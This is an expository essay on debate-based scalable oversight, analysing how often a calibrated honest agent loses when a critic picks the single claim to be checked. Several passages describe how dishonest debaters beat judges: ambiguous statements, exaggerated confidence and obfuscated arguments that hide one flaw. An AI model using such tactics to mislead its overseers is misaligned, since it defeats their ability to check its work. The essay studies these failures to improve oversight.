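# Adversarial selection of the weakest claim and its cost to calibrated reasoning

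## What does it mean to let a critic choose which claim is checked?

AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it cannot check in full, such as long proofs, large changes to software, and research papers with the code behind them. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. In one family of proposals, a second AI system acts as a critic. It looks for the claim in the first system's answer that is most likely to be false and contests it, and the supervisor rules on that claim alone. During training, the ruling becomes a reward or a penalty for the first system, so it shapes how that system later reasons and writes.

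The agent is the system whose answer is under review. The critic is the system or person that looks for flaws, and the judge, which may be a person, a weaker AI model or an automatic checker, rules on what the other two put forward. Adversarial selection means that the party choosing the claim gains if the claim fails. This is hard on liars, as intended. It may also be hard on an honest agent whose conclusion rests on many inferences, each probable but not certain, because some of them will be false and the critic needs to find only one.

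### One path through a large argument

Suppose an agent supports its answer with ten claims, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for six levels. The bottom level holds a million claims, more than any judge will read. A critic who picks one claim at each level leads the judge to a single claim at the bottom in six choices.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which the agent has written a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to shared code) and the critic reviews it. The debate then runs as follows.

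1. The agent submits the code. Its claim that the code works stands on many smaller claims, among them that each function returns the right value for each input.
2. The critic picks one of these and objects that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input.
3. The agent defends the function by tracing it through on that input, which splits the contested claim into a series of steps.
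4. The critic picks one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the function relies on), and objects that the library does not behave as the agent has claimed.
5. The agent cites the library's documentation.
6. The critic replies that the live system runs a version of the library that differs from the documentation.
7. The judge looks up the version.

The agent wins or loses the whole pull request on a question about a library's version number, and the judge never has to understand the pull request itself. If the critic is right about the version, the agent's defence fails, even though the function may still return the right value, because two versions of the library can agree on the input in question.

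The general procedure is recursive. The agent breaks its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic selects one, and the agent must defend it in the same way, until a claim is small enough to judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives detailed rules for the procedure, written after a series of experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people debated answers to physics puzzles. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or challenge an objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the game. The team did not settle how to choose the objection, and to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, later suggested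 that each debater propose a place to continue and that one of the two be picked at random.

Under the single-claim rule, the agent loses if the judge finds the one contested claim false. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. To defend nine, the dishonest debater has to divide the range, and claims there are five primes up to 10, while the honest debater says four. The next round covers only 6 to 10, where the dishonest debater claims two primes and the honest debater claims one. The judge can check these five numbers by hand, find that only 7 is prime, and award the whole debate to the honest debater.

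The rule works perfectly for counting primes. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one part must be wrong, so a good critic can always find an error to contest. If the agent has counted every part correctly, there is no error to find. However, most of the work that people want from AI systems involves matters of degree, which counting primes does not.

### Origins in the 2018 debate proposal

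Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in the 2018 OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate*. In their zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

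The simplest example in "AI safety via debate" is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither of them lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other destinations. A full justification of the right answer would include the whole tree of possible points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path through it. When both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move.

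The mathematical version replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If a single agent presents an answer, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues showed that if two agents debate perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, with no limit on time. The proof assumes a critic who always knows which part is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, and other work has dealt with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

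In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues wanted the single-flaw rule because it lets a short debate reduce a large tree of arguments to its most contentious line. But they conceded that the matter is "subtle" when someone has combined several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

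"AI Safety via Debate" did not test this. Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs revealed pixels to an image classifier, which served as judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The revealed pixels always matched the real image, so neither program could make an honest mistake about its evidence.

### Who selects, and what the verdict rests on

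Critic-based schemes combine the decision about who selects the claim to check with the decision about what the verdict rests on after the judge has examined it. Designers can make these decisions separately.

The harshest combination lets the critic choose the claim and lets the check on that claim decide the whole outcome. The original form of recursive debate works this way, and so does *RLAC* (2025), which trains models to write biographies and computer code. Its critic names one fact or test case that it expects the agent to have got wrong, an outside validator checks it, and the winner takes the whole reward. The obvious alternative is to check every fact, which removes selection but requires many more checks.

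In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics with a critic that may attack any step of a solution. The judge, a weaker model, votes only on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The agent's reward is the share of eight such votes in its favor. If the judge is competent, the critic should gain little from finding a real error that doesn't affect the final answer.

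*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verdict on a single claim but chooses that claim by lottery, with odds based on how the conclusion depends on each claim. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the critic assigns probabilities to the agent's claims, and the agent chooses which probabilities to dispute. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses no critic. Its model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and the training program scores both against the known solution.

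| Scheme | Who selects the claim | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate (Barnes and colleagues) | The critic | The contested claim alone |
| Critic with a validator (*RLAC*) | The critic | The contested claim alone |
| Debate training (Kenton and colleagues) | The critic | The final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it |
| Weighted lottery (Li and colleagues) | Chance | The contested claim alone |
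| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The agent | A score for the critic's stated probabilities |
| Checking every fact | Nobody | The whole answer |
| Reward for stated confidence (Damani and colleagues) | Nobody | The final answer, plus a score for its stated probability |

### Calibration and the honest-rejection rate

An agent is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the claims to which it gives probability *p* turn out true. If a calibrated agent gives ten claims a probability of 80% each, on average eight will be true and two false. The two false claims don't show dishonesty or even poor judgment, because if every claim the agent put at 80% came true, batch after batch, its probabilities would be too low. An agent can also be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about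 how the next toss will land.

A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for probability forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *a*, where *a* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (*q* − *a*)²

If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, an agent that reports 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 when it is true and 0.64 when it is false, which averages 0.16. Reporting either 60% or 100% raises the average to 0.20. In general, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true probability and *q* is the reported one, so it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

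Training debaters on win-or-lose verdicts can teach them to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the better answer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100, because the higher number looks better whenever the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, which scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over a hundred such claims, the exaggerator gains about 2 points on the honest debater from the 98 that are true and loses more than 10 on the two that are false.

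A critic's choice also raises a problem familiar to statisticians. Selective inference is the study of how to draw valid conclusions about a quantity that someone chose after seeing the data. Li and colleagues mention the case of a researcher who calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyses the most surprising one. Part of that statistic's apparent size is a result of the search.

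The honest-rejection rate is the probability that an agent loses, given that it reported its beliefs truthfully and its conclusion is correct. If 1,000 honest answers with correct conclusions go to the critic and 300 lose, the rate is 30%.

Much of the theory of debate avoids the question through its definition of honesty. Li and colleagues prove that an honest agent always wins under their protocol if it can find an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any single claim. Their honest agent answers every subclaim correctly, so its honest-rejection rate is zero by construction. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads, and to decide against a debater on compelling evidence of a lie rather than weigh the overall strength of the two cases. A calibrated agent that makes ten claims at 80% confidence meets neither standard,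 because about two of its claims are false even though it reported its beliefs truthfully.

Evaluating a scheme requires knowing both how often an honest agent loses when its conclusion is right and how often the scheme rejects wrong conclusions. A low rate of honest losses is not enough to recommend a scheme, because a judge who accepted everything would never reject an honest agent but would also never catch a dishonest one.

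## How often does a calibrated agent lose when the critic chooses?

The honest-rejection rate depends mostly on how many claims the agent makes and how likely each one is to be true. In the simplest case, the agent makes *n* claims, each true with probability *p*, and the claims are independent, meaning that one false claim makes the others no more or less likely to be false. The critic recognises every false claim, and the judge always rules correctly. All the claims are then true with probability *p*ⁿ, and the critic wins in every other case:

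Probability that the critic wins = 1 − *p*ⁿ

Statisticians use the same formula when they run many tests at once. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to find how long a task an AI model can finish at a given success rate. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. Solving for *t* also gives the number of claims at which an agent's chance of surviving the critic falls to half, which is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). That is about three claims if each is held at 80%, and about 69 if each is held at 99%.

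Sinha and colleagues assume for this calculation that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. An agent that weighs many pieces of evidence can still reach the right conclusion when some of the evidence is wrong.

### Twenty-one inferences at 80%

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a manuscript was written before 1500. It draws 21 independent inferences from the ink, handwriting, spelling, binding and so on. Each inference has an 80% chance of being true, and the agent states that probability. Its conclusion is right whenever at least 11 of the inferences are true.

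On average, 16.8 of the inferences are true and 4.2 are false. The conclusion fails only if 11 or more are false, which happens about once in a thousand answers, so it is right 99.9% of the time. All 21 are true with probability 0.8²¹, or 0.92%. The critic therefore finds a false inference 99.1% of the time. The honest-rejection rate, which counts only answers with a correct conclusion, is also 99.1%. (If the conclusion needed all 21 inferences to be true, it would nearly always be wrong, and the agent would deserve to lose.)

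More evidence raises both the conclusion's accuracy and the critic's win rate. With a single inference at 80%, the conclusion is right 80% of the time, and the critic wins only in the 20% of cases where it is wrong. With five inferences and a majority rule, the conclusion is right 94% of the time and the critic wins 67% of the time. An agent that wanted only to avoid losing to the critic would stop at one inference, even though its conclusion would be wrong about 200 times as often as with 21 inferences.

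The table gives the critic's chance of winning for other numbers of claims.

| Number of claims | Each true with probability 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 21 | 99.1% | 89% | 66% | 19% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 63% |

Arguments with dozens of claims are common. When Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics problems, each had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been expanded. If a full argument has 60 claims and each is 99% likely to be true, there is a 45% chance that at least one is false.

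In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers (99.2%), and an average of 4.7 per paper. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had a potentially substantive mistake, one that might change a result or mislead a reader. Nearly all of these papers would lose under the single-claim rule, even though most of the flagged mistakes were minor.

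### Why contested claims nearly always fail

Suppose the agent with 21 inferences per answer gives 1,000 answers. Of the 21,000 inferences, about 16,800 are true, as its stated 80% confidence implies. The critic contests one inference in each answer, and about 991 of those are false. Less than 1% of the contested inferences are therefore true, compared with 84% of the 20,000 that the critic leaves alone.

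The agent's probabilities are still calibrated. A figure of 80% applies to an inference picked without regard to whether it is true, but the critic looks for a false one and contests a true inference only when the answer contains no false ones. A judge who recorded only the contested claims would see an agent that says 80% and is right 1% of the time, and would mistake it for wildly overconfident, when the gap comes entirely from how the critic chooses claims.

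### What the judge learns from the verdict

The calibrated agent's high loss rate might be tolerable if careless agents lost much more often. Suppose a careless agent also states 80% for each of its 21 inferences, but each is only as likely to be true as a coin flip is to land heads. Its conclusion is right only half the time. All 21 inferences are true in only one of about 2.1 million answers, so the critic practically always beats it.

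The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence under the first explanation divided by the probability of seeing it under the second. For the verdict that the critic found a false claim, it is

0.9999995 / 0.9908 ≈ 1.01

in favour of the careless agent. A judge who began with even odds between the two agents would move from 50% to 50.2% that this one is careless. The verdict says just as little about the conclusion itself. If the judge already knows that the agent is calibrated, a false inference raises the probability that the conclusion is wrong from 0.097% to 0.098%.

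A win is very strong evidence that an agent is calibrated rather than careless, but wins are rare. The critic finds nothing to contest in 0.92% of the calibrated agent's answers and 0.00005% of the careless agent's, a ratio of about 19,000 to 1. In 1,000 answers, the calibrated agent wins about nine times and the careless agent almost certainly never does. Training on these verdicts favours the calibrated agent, but the two agents receive the same penalty in more than 99% of their answers.

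### Critics that miss some errors

Real critics overlook things. Suppose the critic recognises each false claim with probability *s* and never mistakes a true claim for a false one. A claim gives the critic an opening only if it is false and the critic notices, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *p*). The critic then wins with probability

1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *p*))ⁿ

With 21 inferences at 80% confidence, a critic that notices only 30% of false claims wins 73% of the time. A perfect critic would win equally often against 21 inferences at 94%. The 73% figure assumes that the critic stays silent when it notices nothing. If it has to contest a claim anyway, it will sometimes pick a false one by luck, which raises its chance of winning to 77%.

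A weaker critic's verdict is also more informative. At *s* = 0.3, the critic beats the careless agent 97% of the time and the calibrated agent 73% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a loss is 1.33. With a perfect critic, the ratio is only 1.01 because both agents lose almost every time.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some estimates of *s*. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement about pre-registration. Under the formula for the 21 inferences, the critic's chance of winning is 73% at the worst system's rate, 96% at the best system's rate, and 98.7% at the pooled rate.

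These figures probably overstate the critics' ability. The best system returned 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak counted a planted error as caught if any comment matched it. A critic that may contest only one claim has to rank a real error first. A careful agent's errors may also be unusually hard to spot. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models notice legal citations that don't support the text. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions. At those rates, the critic would still win against the 21 inferences 80% to 93% of the time.

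Critics trained to contest a single claim have done much worse than this. In the biography experiments in *RLAC*, the smaller of the two trained models wrote eight-sentence biographies with about 26 facts each, of which 81.7% were correct. A perfect critic would find an error in more than 99% of such biographies. Late in training, the validator still upheld about 60% of the facts the critic contested, so the critic won about 40% of the time. If the errors were independent, a critic with that record would recognise at most about one false fact in ten. The critic, like the agent, had only 4 billion parameters, and stronger critics should come closer to the perfect case.

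### Errors that occur together

Errors are often not independent. If the agent has misunderstood how scribes worked in the fifteenth century, several of its inferences about the manuscript will be wrong together. When errors cluster, more answers contain no error, so the critic can find one in fewer answers.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) deals with clustering in process tracing, a method that political scientists use to test explanations against documents and interviews. Its model gives every pair of observations the same correlation. In its main example, the evidence favours a theory by 20.7 to 1 if the observations are independent, 13.8 to 1 if the correlation is 0.02, and 2.2 to 1 if it is 0.30. Applying the same model to the 21 inferences, with a perfect critic, gives the following results.

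| Correlation between inferences | Critic wins | Conclusion is right | Honest-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.02 | 97.9% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| 0.30 | 71% | 87% | 66% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Clustering lowers the penalty but also makes the conclusion less reliable. In the last row, the 21 inferences are either all correct or all wrong, so the critic wins only when the conclusion is wrong.

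How much errors cluster in practice depends on the model and the task. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) marked each fact in long AI-written answers as supported or unsupported, and found almost no correlation between errors at nearby positions. But the calculation compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it cannot detect whether errors cluster in certain answers. The 2,500 papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked allow a rough test for that kind of clustering. If mistakes fell on papers independently at the average rate, about 24 papers would have none. The checker found none in 19, so there is little sign of clustering, although a checker told to look for mistakes may tend to return a few for any paper.

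Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect, so treating their errors as independent may be a fair approximation in tasks of this kind.

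### Judges who reject true claims

The judge can also be wrong. If it rejects 5% of true claims, this makes almost no difference to the agent with 21 inferences at 80%, because the critic nearly always has a false one to contest. It matters much more to an agent whose 21 claims are each 99% likely to be true. With a perfect judge, the critic beats this agent 19% of the time. If the critic has to contest a true claim whenever it finds no false one, and can't foresee the judge's mistakes, the figure rises to 23%. If the critic has learned which true claims the judge will reject, it rises to 72%. In that case, the critic's chance of winning is 1 − (*p*(1 − *f*))ⁿ, where *f* is the share of true claims that the judge rejects.

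AI judges sometimes reject sound work, especially when told to look for faults. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. When told to hunt for errors, one model rejected as many as 37.3% of the correct proofs. Instructions to check each step strictly also made models more likely to reject correct proofs, perhaps because a step that looks inconsistent by itself can make sense within the whole argument. A judge who rules on one contested claim sees even less of that argument. However, these error rates are for entire proofs, and the rate for a single claim should be lower.

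A critic's objection can also mislead the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired weak judges with stronger critics on problems in code, logic and mathematics. In one pairing, the judge's recall was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. In another, it fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Some of the drop may occur because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's view without scrutiny.

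Across all of Elasky and colleagues' debates, adding the critic did not make judges reject more correct answers. But their critic could agree with an answer it thought was right, whereas a critic under the single-claim rule gains nothing by agreeing. When a calibrated agent makes 21 claims at 99% confidence, all of them are true in 81% of its answers, and any objection the critic raises to those answers is mistaken.

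## When does one false claim justify rejecting the conclusion?

A false claim counts against a conclusion only as far as the conclusion depends on it. Support is conjunctive if the conclusion fails whenever any one claim fails, and redundant if the conclusion survives the failure of some claims. The dating of the manuscript has redundant support, because it needs only 11 of its 21 inferences to be true. If it needed all 21, its support would be conjunctive, and the critic would be right to reject the dating over one false inference.

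Many arguments fall between these extremes. The table varies how many of the 21 independent inferences the conclusion needs, again with each inference at 80% and a perfect critic.

| Inferences the conclusion needs | Conclusion is right | Share of the critic's wins in which the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 19 | 18% | 83% |
| 17 | 59% | 42% |
| 15 | 89% | 11% |
| 13 | 98.6% | 1.5% |
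| 11 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The critic wins 99.1% of the time in every row, but the share of those wins in which the conclusion is wrong depends on how many true inferences the conclusion needs. That share is about five in six when the conclusion needs 19 and only about one in seventy when it needs 13. A judge who looks only at the contested inference cannot tell which row applies.

Even when confidence in each claim is high, the effect of one false claim depends on whether the conclusion needs all of them. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in each of 21 claims. If they are the steps of a proof, the proof has about an 81% chance of being sound, and one false step invalidates it. The theorem may still be true, but this proof no longer gives a reason to believe it. If the claims are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion needs only a majority of them to be true, one false claim leaves the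 conclusion almost as certain as before.

Real arguments often mix the two structures. Suppose the agent dates the manuscript by three independent lines of reasoning, from the ink, the handwriting and the binding. Each line has five steps, each with a 90% chance of being true, and holds only if all five are true. The conclusion is right if at least one line holds. Each line holds 59% of the time, so the conclusion is right 93% of the time. The critic finds a false step in 79% of the answers, but the conclusion is still right in 91% of those.

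### Chains, cables and ladders

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce complained that Descartes had replaced the many-sided argument of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, often resting on inconspicuous premises. He wanted philosophers to imitate the successful sciences and trust "the multitude and variety" of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He thought their reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very thin if there are enough of them, rather than a chain, which is "no stronger than its weakest link".

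Peirce added that the fibres of a cable must be "intimately connected". Applying this to evidence needs some care, because inferences that share an assumption tend to fail together. Evidence is strongest when its claims all bear on the same conclusion but could go wrong in different ways.

People also mistake arguments that need every step for cumulative ones, in which each additional good argument makes the conclusion more likely. Law (2017), in *A cumulative case for existence of god*, describes a five-step argument whose later steps are that a certain being must be a person, omniscient, and supremely good. Defenders call the case cumulative and compare it to a series of ladders up a mountain, each starting where the last one ended. Law questions whether it is cumulative, and a climber would need every ladder. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being right, all five would be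 right 33% of the time, and adding a sixth step with the same chance would reduce that to 26%.

### Leaky buckets

The philosopher Antony Flew denied that failed arguments could add up to anything. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), he compared them to leaky buckets: if one can't hold water, there is no reason to think that ten can. Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, quotes this remark and replies that it confuses arguments that fall short of proof with arguments that give no support. He separates two questions about a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, given background knowledge *k*:

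- Does the evidence raise the probability of the hypothesis, so that P(*h* | *e* & *k*) > P(*h* | *k*)?
- Does the evidence make the hypothesis more likely than not, so that P(*h* | *e* & *k*) > ½?

Several pieces of evidence can each raise the probability of a conclusion without making it probable, yet make it probable together. In Swinburne's example, Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and was near the scene when she was murdered. None of these facts alone makes it probable that he killed her, but all of them together may. Two invalid deductive arguments can also combine into a valid one. "All students have long hair" doesn't show that Smith has long hair, and neither does "Smith is a student", but the two together do.

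Some invented numbers show how much a refutation should lower confidence in a case like this. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against Smith's guilt before any evidence, and each fact is five times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, independently of the others. One fact raises the probability of guilt from about 5% to 20%, two raise it to 56%, and all three raise it to 86%. If the blood then turns out to come from a nosebleed, the probability falls back to 56%. The defence has justified that reduction, but the single-claim rule would go much further and reject the whole case.

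Flew's buckets still describe some arguments well. If a piece of evidence is just as likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, it adds nothing, and neither do ten such pieces. A judge weighing claims together therefore has to decide whether each one is weak evidence or none, which usually means examining them one at a time.

### An author who expects mistakes

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author in much the same position as the calibrated agent. The author believes every statement in a new book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that the new book contains at least one false statement, and admits it in the preface. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

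Makinson's tentative solution was that it can be rational to hold each belief in a set even if the set as a whole is not rational. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to hold a rational set, although there is nothing wrong with any of them individually. Decades later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concluded that people cannot reliably join uncertain conclusions with "and".

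A calibrated agent avoids the contradiction by assigning probabilities. It can give 80% to each of its 21 inferences and 99.1% to the statement that at least one is false. The single-claim rule restores the contradiction by treating every claim as a flat assertion. If the agent adds an honest preface saying that at least one inference is false, the critic's chance of winning rises from 99.1% to 100%, because the preface is false if all 21 inferences are true.

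### Pollock's weakest link

The philosopher John Pollock rejected the idea that the strength of an argument behaves like a probability. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the weakest link principle, which makes an argument exactly as strong as its weakest premise or inference. If several separate arguments support the same conclusion, Pollock gives the conclusion the strength of the best one:

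Strength of an argument = the minimum over its premises and inferences

Strength of a conclusion = the maximum over the arguments for it

Pollock's main example is an engineer who uses 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. If each measurement has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. On the probabilistic view, the engineer could never be justified in relying on the result. He replies that engineers make such calculations without hesitation, so the probabilistic view must be wrong.

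The example is less convincing than it looks. If the bridge needed all 100 measurements to be right, the engineer would get the girder wrong 63 times in 100 and should not be confident. Engineers can be confident because the support for the design is redundant. Most measurement errors are small, and a safety margin absorbs them.

Pollock also denies that independent reasons for a claim automatically add up. If Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, that is a reason to believe it, and people naturally become more confident if Smith says the same. But Pollock imagines a community whose members tend to confirm each other's statements only when the statements are made up. There, Smith's agreement is a reason to believe Brown less. Pollock thinks the listener needs to know how often reports are true when two people agree, and cannot calculate this from how often each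 person tells the truth.

This is a sound warning against counting claims as though they were independent, but a judge who relies on the weakest link principle can't distinguish between two very different cases. If the conclusion about the manuscript needs all 21 inferences, they form one argument whose weakest part has a strength of 80%. If each inference is a separate argument, the best of them also has a strength of 80%. Pollock doesn't treat strengths as probabilities, but a supervisor needs to know how often the agent is right, which is 0.9% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

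Even Pollock's principle is less strict than the single-claim rule, because a false premise defeats only the argument that uses it, not separate arguments for the same conclusion.

### Facts judged singly and together in court

American courts have argued over the same problem. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a Border Patrol agent stopped a vehicle near the Mexican border. The appeals court held that seven of the agent's observations deserved no weight, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*. The court seemed to dismiss any observation that had a possible innocent explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis" and required judges to consider all the circumstances together.

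The Supreme Court repeated the point in April 2026, in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* Just before 2 a.m., a police officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle. Two people ran from a car as he arrived, and the driver began to back out of the parking space with a rear door still open. The local appeals court excluded the call and the passengers' flight from its analysis, and found that the late hour and the car's movement were not enough to justify stopping the driver. The Supreme Court reversed because the passengers' flight changed the meaning of what the driver did next.

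Justice Jackson argued in dissent that any readable opinion has to weigh the facts one by one before combining them, and that the majority had done so too. Both sides could be right, because a judge can examine claims separately without letting the verdict rest on any single one. These cases also concern reasonable suspicion, a low standard that leaves room for innocent explanations. A supervisor checking whether computer code is safe needs much more certainty.

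*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) raised this question about scientific evidence. An electrician with lung cancer blamed exposure to chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied on a group of studies taken together. The Supreme Court examined four studies of human populations one by one and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, wrote that scientists may properly reach a conclusion by weighing all the available evidence, even if no single study is sufficient.

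The four studies had different faults. One concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and didn't mention PCBs, so, like one of Flew's leaky buckets, it added almost nothing to the case. Another found more lung cancer deaths than expected among workers at a PCB plant, but the increase was not statistically significant. A result like this is weak evidence by itself but can become strong in combination with others. Rejecting both studies because neither proves the case alone ignores this difference.

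### Arguments with one hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano learned why it is dangerous for a judge to simply forgive a few false claims when they ran experiments with human debaters. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who couldn't solve them. The team first recruited judges from an online platform, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. After that, it accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but couldn't rely on their own knowledge of physics.

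Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers then let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. If the teammate's answer didn't match the debater's later account, the judge could see the inconsistency.

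A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument for a wrong answer in which almost every step was true. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, so there had to be a flaw somewhere, but neither knew where. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Researchers call this kind of argument "obfuscated".

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In these examples, checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find the mistake, because it was unclear at each early branch which half of the argument contained it.

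The evidence comes from a small group of people, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. When a reader asked about this, the researchers said they would welcome such experiments. They also pointed out that the argument only has to fool the judge. An expert may find it suspicious but be unable to explain why in terms a layperson can assess.

### A composite number whose factors nobody knows

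Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. It is composite, meaning it is the product of smaller whole numbers, but nobody had found its factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors besides itself.

The honest debater applies to a number a test that identifies composites without finding their factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater chooses a value X and claims both that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without doing something close to factoring the number.

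The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong without knowing which. If both sides keep dividing their claims into smaller ones, the judge always ends up with one debater saying that a step is true and the other saying that it is very probably true but might not be. The step is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

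Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them. In the dishonest argument, exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, so each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. If errors are independent, an honest agent that is 99% sure of its own conclusion must be about 99.999% sure of each step. The judge must therefore distinguish 99.9% from 99.999% on a single step. If the honest agent cautiously admits a 0.1% doubt about each step, it states the same confidence as an agent hiding one fatal flaw. Those doubts also imply a 63% chance that something in its argument is wrong.

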